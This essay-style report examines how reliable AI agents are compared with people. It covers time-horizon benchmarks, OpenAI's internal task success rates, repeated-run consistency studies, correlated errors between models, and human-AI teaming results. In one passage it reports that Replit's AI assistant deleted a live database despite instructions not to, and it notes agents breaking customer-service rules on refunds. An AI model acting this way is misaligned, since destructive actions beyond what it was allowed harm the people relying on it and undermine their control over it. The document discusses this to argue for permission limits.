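Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not measure reliable performance. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%.

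METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. They can be roughly estimated from the shape of METR's curve, though. Raising the required success rate from 50% (odds of 1:1) to 80% (4:1) makes GPT-5's horizon about 5.5 times shorter. If the same relationship between odds and horizon held at higher success rates, GPT-5's horizon would be about four minutes at 95% (19:1) and 30 seconds at 99%.

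These extrapolations are shaky. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so its time horizon estimates in that range are rough.

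Marcus is right that the 50% horizon overstates what a user can depend on. But the 80% horizon has also grown, from 25 minutes to 4 hours in less than a year, so agents have become more dependable on tasks of a given length.

An AI agent with a 50% success rate overall can still be consistent on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who had learned which tasks it always completed could depend on it for those.

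### Test tasks and real work

METR's test tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, agents don't have to coordinate with anyone, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

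That goes too far, since a model that can't complete tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones. But the differences matter. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR graded the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Its November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

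OpenAI has measured how well its agents complete real tasks assigned by its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of work. The table also includes two rates from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

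| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's training | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Suppose researchers gave agents equal numbers of two kinds of task, with success rates of 79% and 25%. The average would be 52%. If the easier kind grew to 70% of the total, the average would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. The share of harder tasks could also grow, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work.

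In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI estimate already allows for some tasks being vague or impossible.

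Some of this gap arises because the two sides measure a task's length differently. METR's testers were new to each project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who knew the work well might finish up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap, which supports Naam's view that real work is harder for agents than test tasks.

These figures don't show whether the agents are less dependable than people, because OpenAI didn't measure how often a colleague would complete the same tasks. A colleague could also ask what a vague request meant, whereas OpenAI counts only tasks that the agent completes on its own.

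### Why use an agent that fails half the time?

Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Their preference makes sense if checking the work is quick, even though agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time per task is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. Delegating the task saves time whenever:

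agent's success rate > time to check / time to do the task

Here the threshold is only about 17%. The agent's speed and cost also matter, but an agent can be very useful without being dependable.

The calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correction. If the researcher missed one failure in ten, about 5% of all tasks would end in an unnoticed error, and these would make up about a tenth of the work the researcher accepted.

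### AI work compared with professionals' work

In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, experts compare AI models' work with professionals' work on the same office tasks. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the professionals 74.9% of the time. Several newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

The 74.9% counts ties as well as wins, so equal performance would score above 50%. If two equally good workers tied on 20% of tasks, each would win 40% and score 60%. The professionals won the other 25.1% of comparisons, so GPT-5.2 won more often than it lost unless almost half were ties.

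That is good evidence of average quality but weak evidence of dependability. In the other 25.1% of cases, the AI's work might have been slightly less polished than the professional's, or it might have contained an error that cost a client millions. A win rate counts either outcome as one loss. It also doesn't show whether the model would win again on the same task.

### The same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues, whose four-part definition of reliability includes consistency, did measure this. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, on tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline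 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each request, with simulated faults such as failed logins, and with changes to the data format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The parts of reliability changed by different amounts:

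- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- **Robustness** depended on the type of change. Most agents coped well with faults and new data formats, but many still did worse when the team reworded a request without changing its meaning.
- **Calibration** improved noticeably, but agents didn't get better at telling their successes from their failures on GAIA, and some of the newest got worse.
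- **Rule-following** improved too. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious breaches were rare. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The low consistency scores are partly due to the formula, which gives full marks to a model that never completes a task. A better model that completes it half the time scores lower. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

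The test conditions may also have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use, because the team turned off, where possible, the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. With only 26 customer-service tasks, one or two unusual tasks could noticeably change a model's score.

No people took the same tests, so the results show that agents are inconsistent but not that they are less consistent than people. Human office workers can be very inconsistent too, as the software developers and insurance underwriters in the research on noise described earlier were. An airline could make a rough comparison by giving the 26 requests, with varied wording, to five trained staff and counting how often they reached different outcomes.

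### Twenty programs for one contest

Perrett and colleagues directly compared consistency, using a statistics contest from 2016. Contestants had to estimate how much a treatment had changed an outcome for the people who received it. This is difficult when treatment isn't random, since people who get a drug may be sicker than those who don't. The organisers took 58 facts about each person from a real study and simulated who received the treatment and what happened to them, so they knew the correct answer. They created 7,700 datasets, and each team wrote a single program to analyse them all from a detailed description, without seeing the data.

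Perrett and colleagues gave the same description to GPT-5.2 Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and had it write 20 programs independently.

| Result | Programs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't run | 3 | Various |
| Gave extreme errors | 5 | A weighting method that the model coded itself |
| Gave poor estimates | 4 | A weighting method that the model coded itself |
| Matched mid-ranking human entries | 8 | An existing software package |

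None of the 20 programs matched the best human entries. The eight good programs all used the same package, which handles the difficult statistics automatically. When the model tried to code a method from scratch, it made subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the people whose results it had estimated least accurately.

The typical error of the five worst programs ranged from about 3 standard deviations of the outcome to 219 billion. For comparison, statisticians consider a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The typical error across the human entries had a standard deviation of only 0.029.

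The programs with these huge average errors failed in different ways. Program 14 had a typical error of 3.07 and a bias of −2.8. Its noise was therefore only about 1.3, by the equation that splits error into bias and noise, so it was wrong by a similar amount, in the same direction, on most datasets. Program 19 had a typical error of 1,160 but a bias of less than 5, so nearly all of its error was noise. Because the measure squares each error, errors of about +88,000 and −51,000 standard deviations on just two datasets would be enough to produce both figures, so Program 19 may have failed on a couple of datasets or on thousands.

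A believable wrong answer is also more dangerous than an absurdly large error. Anyone who looked at the results would reject a finding that a drug had changed patients' blood pressure by a billion standard deviations. The eight good programs had a less obvious problem, because their 95% uncertainty intervals contained the true answer less often than those of most human entries, so a reader would have had too much confidence in their results.

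### Was the contest a fair comparison?

The people in the contest were a strong comparison group. Nine of the expert entries came from teams of PhD-level statisticians who chose to take part and were competing to win. The organisers made the other nine after the contest by combining features of the best methods, so half of the expert entries benefited from hindsight. An ordinary company that needed this analysis would probably not employ such specialists.

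The comparison also counted all 20 of the model's programs, each a separate attempt, whereas a team presumably tested and revised its program before entering it. Some of the drafts that the statisticians threw away might not have run. A fairer test would let the model write several programs, try them on made-up data with a known answer, and submit the best one.

A simple check could have raised the chance of picking a good program at random from 40% to 67%. Eight of the 20 programs were good, and discarding the three that didn't run and the five with extreme errors would have left 12 to choose from.

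Perrett and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that better instructions might have produced better programs. They argue that writing such instructions takes expertise in statistics, so any improvement would reflect the person's skill, not the model's. This is a good reply if the instructions tell the model which method to use, but a weaker one if they only say "test your program before submitting it", which a manager with no statistical training could write.

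They also argue that people can't be relied on to catch AI errors, citing a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud service and a law firm's court filing that referred to invented cases. Those incidents show that checks sometimes fail, but not how often, because nobody has counted the errors people caught.

The human entries also had failures. Two gave uncertainty intervals that averaged about 5 and 6 standard deviations wide, which is too wide to be useful. But no human entry failed nearly as badly as the five worst AI programs, and the comparison is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.2 Codex was less dependable than specialists when nobody checked its work.

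The size of the gap is uncertain. Eight of the 20 programs either didn't run or gave extreme errors, and with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for that failure rate is about 19% to 64%. That rate also applies to only one model and one task. The contest would be easy to repeat with newer models, since a computer can score the entries.

### Why people seem dependable at work

An employee's work is usually checked before it reaches a customer. The employee rereads it, a colleague may review it, and someone else may notice a mistake before it does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person makes a serious error in 10% of tasks, catches 70% of those errors by checking, and has a reviewer who catches 70% of the rest. Only 0.9% of the tasks then reach the customer with a serious error. If an agent makes serious errors in 5% of tasks and nobody checks its work, the customer receives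 errors in all 5%, more than five times the person's rate.

Comparing the agent's first attempt with the person's finished work would therefore be misleading. If the same checks caught the same share of the agent's errors, only 0.45% of its tasks would reach the customer with an error.

Agents may not benefit from checks as much as people do, though. To correct its own work, an agent has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and on GAIA this ability hasn't improved. Agents may also ask too few questions. In the programming comparison described earlier, the AI agent uncovered fewer of a simulated customer's unstated requirements than people did. Checking work and asking questions are partly skills that people bring to a job, so a test that doesn't allow them can underestimate people.

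Employers also design jobs to guard against human failings. A large payment may need two signatures, and a new employee may not have permission to delete records. Pan and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for AI agents. They suggest specifying each agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, with written procedures that set out which tools it may use, when it must stop or ask for help, and which actions need a person's approval. The agent would have as little authority as an untrusted computer account, and separate software would enforce its limits so that it could not waive them.

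Limits on what an agent is permitted to do matter most for rare, severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Better instructions might not have prevented this, but withholding permission to delete the database would have.

Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when an agent recognises that it can't support a conclusion and passes the task to a person. Many tests would record that as a failure. On those tests, an agent that completes 70% of its tasks and hands over the other 30% would score lower than one that completes 75% and gets the rest wrong without warning, even though most employers would prefer the first.

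An agent needs to be more dependable when nobody reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers review what they produce. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but it could be unacceptable in a service where its decisions take effect before anyone sees them.

AI work gets harder to review as the amount of it grows. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. A researcher who divided an hour equally among 16 agents would have less than four minutes to check each one.

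## Do people and AI make the same mistakes, and does combining them help?

People and AI models tend to find the same questions hard, but many of their mistakes are different. AI models share more mistakes with each other than with people, so a second model is often a weaker check on the first than it seems. People usually do better with AI's help than without it, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone, because people often can't tell when the AI is right.

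### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose a doctor and an AI system read the same 100 scans and each gets 90 right. Whether using both helps depends on which scans they get wrong. If they misread the same ten, using both catches no extra errors. If they have no errors in common, every error shows up as a disagreement that a third reader could settle.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to distinguish these situations. It is kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, applied to whether each answer was right instead of to the answers themselves. Two judges overlap on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the overlap expected by chance is:

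chance overlap = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For the doctor and the AI, chance overlap is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Error consistency is 1 if they miss the same ten scans, 0 if they share one miss, and about −0.11 if they share none.

The score can't reach 1 when the two judges differ in accuracy. If one is 90% accurate and the other 60%, the score can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker judge also misses every case the better one misses. A low score between judges with very different accuracies is therefore poor evidence that their errors are unrelated.

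Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain. The pictures were deliberately odd and the networks are now old, but the same pattern appeared, in a weaker form, in a later and more practical test.

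In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and AI agents used the same search tool to answer 500 questions about a collection of 800 documents. The people and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each answered about 82% of the questions correctly. The people solved 54 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 53 that the people missed. Error consistency, which measures how much two solvers' mistakes overlap beyond chance, was 0.24 between the people and the model, compared with about 0.43 between pairs of AI models with similar accuracy.

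These figures imply that the people and the model missed 30 to 36 of the same questions, about twice as many as chance would predict. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 93%. When only the people were wrong, they had usually found the right page but misread it. When only the model was wrong, it was as likely to have failed to find the right document as to have misread it.

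### Are AI mistakes stranger than human ones?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors differ from human errors in their weirdness, rather than in their number or severity. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. A language model's mistakes, they argue, don't cluster around particular topics, and the model is just as confident when it is wrong. Many safeguards rely on patterns in human error. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes after doing one task for too long. If AI errors were random and the model showed no doubt, people couldn't save effort by checking only the hard or uncertain cases.

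Recent models do tend to make mistakes on questions that people find hard, so the claim that AI mistakes don't cluster is too strong for them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 questions about the best explanation for a set of facts. People were right 82.5% of the time on the questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a problem about everyday cause and effect could mislead both people and models.

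Models sometimes miss questions that most people answer correctly, and sometimes solve ones that people miss. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often wrongly answered "torch". In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed.

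*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) seems to support Schneier and Sanders more directly. It found that language models were not reliably worse at marking the exam questions on which human markers disagreed. However, markers may disagree because the marking criteria are vague, so this is a weaker test of whether people and AI find the same things difficult. Checking hard cases a second time should therefore catch many AI errors, but not those in cases that looked easy.

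The evidence on whether confidence matches accuracy is more mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models, which were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. Their confidence rose with their accuracy, and like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One task was to guess a person's age at death to within a given number of years. Models that reason step by step had a stated confidence of 54% and a 54% chance of being right, while the other models had a stated confidence of 67% and a 53% chance.

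Newer models can be well calibrated on one task and not on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, whereas some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age, and for five of them, more confident answers were no more likely to be right than less confident ones, or were even less likely to be. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of 15 models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and several did worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence.

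Models can even predict, to some extent, which research problems they can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open conjectures in geometry, 87 of which it then attempted. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 71% figure may understate how well the model can predict its own success, because it had already left out every conjecture it judged itself unlikely to settle.

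An AI system's confidence can therefore be useful only on tasks where somebody has checked that its more confident answers are more often correct. Schneier and Sanders also suggest combining a model's answers to several wordings of the same question. This helps less if the answers share the same errors.

### Do different models give the same wrong answer?

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

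Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would presumably fall for the same ones. Wrong official answers could also contribute, because every model that gives the right answer then appears to make the same mistake. That would affect the most accurate models most. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers choose.

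The choice of measure matters even more for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error was the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so an unexpected event pushed all three errors in the same direction. Two excellent forecasters working independently would also have strongly correlated errors on this measure.

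*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides better evidence from a test in which models picked the better of two answers and their choices were checked against trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models barely changed the correlation among leading models on this test.

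### What are ten opinions worth?

Averaging several judgments reduces noise, but much less if the judgments share errors. Suppose n judges are equally noisy and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average is:

variance of the average = variance of one judgment × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

In the variance of the sum, each of the n judgments contributes its own variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges contributes r times that variance. Dividing the total by n² gives the formula.

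The scattered grant assessor described earlier gave scores with a variance of 225. The table shows the variance of the average score from a panel of such assessors.

| Number of judges | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 225 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 144 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 136 |

Averaging ten judges with unrelated errors reduces the variance by 90%, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 36%. Ten such judges are equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges (10 / 6.4), and adding more can never raise that above about 1.7 (1 / 0.6). Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

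By the same formula, the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, barely better than the 92% for one model. Using different models is still better than repeating one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to 2.2.

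A panel's reliability depends on its models' accuracy as well as their independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of the three best models alone.

People on a panel share errors too, since they often have the same training. It would be unfair to compare a panel of AI models with an ideal panel of people whose errors are unrelated.

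### One model in every office

If an insurer's offices all used the same model, with its random settings turned off, identical applications would get identical quotes. This would remove the variation between offices that the noise audits found, but every office would share the model's bias.

Suppose staff at 100 offices each price one policy. Their errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The total is typically off by about $100,000, because most of the errors cancel. Now suppose the offices switch to a model that prices every policy $5,000 too low. Most quotes are closer to the correct price than before, but the total is $500,000 too low.

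The same problem can affect a whole market. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker even when society would be better off with noisier, independent evaluators.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which each employer interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used one model and it always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people.

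Twenty employers with perfect judgment and the same vacancy would also interview the same quarter of applicants, so the overlap isn't harmful in itself. Sharing a model harms the good applicants it misjudges, because they can't get a second chance elsewhere. Similarly, if every ethics committee followed the same model, resubmitting a rejected trial would be pointless, even if the model had been wrong to reject it.

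### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

Combining people and AI usually doesn't help, according to two large analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) did the same for generative AI, such as chatbots, using 420 mostly newer papers. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

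| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The second row of the 2026 analysis is based on only 171 of its 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses agree closely, and they cover almost entirely different studies. A small part of the shortfall may come from picking the better of the human and the AI after seeing their scores, which favours whichever scored higher by luck.

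For a pair to beat its better member on yes-or-no questions, the two must make different errors, and the person must be good at settling their disagreements. Suppose that in 100 cases, only the AI is right in 30 and only the person is right in 12. The pair beats the AI only if it settles more than 30 of those 42 disagreements correctly, or 71%. In general:

break-even share = disagreements the stronger one gets right / all disagreements

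The document search test is close to the easiest possible case, because its break-even share is 54/107, just over half. The person has to get a larger share right as the gap between the person and the AI grows.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much the benefit of combining people with AI depends on the person. Participants did two tasks with help from an AI system that was 73% accurate on both by itself. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

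In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs beat both members by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was stronger. The 2026 analysis casts some doubt on the benefit of pairing when people are stronger. In it, generative AI helped people most when the AI was stronger, and when people were stronger, pairs did not beat them by a wide margin. Pairs in which the person is stronger will also become less common as AI overtakes people on more tasks.

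In the 2026 analysis, pairs of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task, as in the Swedish breast screening trial, where software determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The 2024 analysis found losses on tasks that involved choosing between options and a small, uncertain gain on tasks that involved creating something. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something else that varied between them could explain the results.

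Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that pairs tended to do better when people learned whether their decisions had been right. When the AI explained its answers, pairs tended to outperform their better member alone if people also got feedback, and to do worse than that member if they didn't. That makes sense, because a plausible explanation for a wrong answer can mislead someone who never finds out that it was wrong.

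Even specialists find it hard to combine their own judgment with AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight, much as most bail judges did when they overruled a risk score. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own opinions. If a radiologist is suspicious of a shadow on an X-ray and the AI flags the same shadow, the flag is only partly new evidence, and counting it in full makes the radiologist too confident.

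### Why did a chatbot's users do worse than the chatbot?

People can also miss much of the benefit of an AI system by telling it too little or overlooking its best suggestion. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of an illness and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

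| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot were significantly better at naming relevant conditions and about equally good at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important information in their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. Users then left many of the relevant conditions the models had mentioned out of their answers. Picking out the correct conditions was harder because the models suggested an average of 2.2 per conversation, and only about a third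 of these were correct.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All three models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take more care over the answer. But the study is strong evidence that you can't tell from a model's score alone how well its users will do. Testing with simulated patients didn't reliably predict this either, because they got better results than real people and failed in different places.

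Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should test people and AI together much more often. They cite evidence that making an AI system more accurate can make the human-AI pair less accurate, because people find it harder to predict when a more complex system will fail. They accept that such tests are slow and expensive, and would reserve full trials with real users for systems close to release. Self-driving cars would still need to be tested on their own.

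### Do people trust AI too much or too little?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct an unfair grade. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, already marked right or wrong, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an AI system had.

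In the harsh version, teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. When it was labelled as coming from AI, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger (95% confidence interval, 0.1 to 0.5 points). In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference.

Deference to AI was only a small part of the problem. The suggested grade was three points too low, and teachers left nearly half of that error in place even when they thought the grade came from a colleague. The teachers had the correct answers in front of them, but real grading is less clear-cut, which could make them rely on AI more or trust their own judgment more.

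It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh grades from AI because they saw it as competent and accountable. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, and they gave these ratings after grading, so they may have answered partly to justify what they had already done. The experiment shows that people can consider AI less able than a colleague and still follow it.

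In other experiments, people reacted more harshly to AI's mistakes than to human ones. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more widely from an AI system's error than from a comparable human error, so one system's failure damaged their view of other AI systems. This was apparently because people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

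These results are compatible because people lose trust only after they notice an error. Nobody told the Greek teachers that the AI's grade was wrong, and many left much of the error uncorrected. In the other experiments, people knew that the AI had failed. Someone could therefore accept an AI system's errors for months because they hadn't noticed them, then reject its good advice after one obvious mistake.

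Both reactions can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and its user 80%. A user who learns the outcome of every case has a 65% chance of seeing the AI make at least one mistake in the first ten. A user who then stops using it will make twice as many errors as the AI would have. A user who never learns the outcomes may keep following the AI even if its accuracy falls to 70%. Regular reports on past results, like those suggested for bail judges, could help with both problems if they covered the AI as well as the user.
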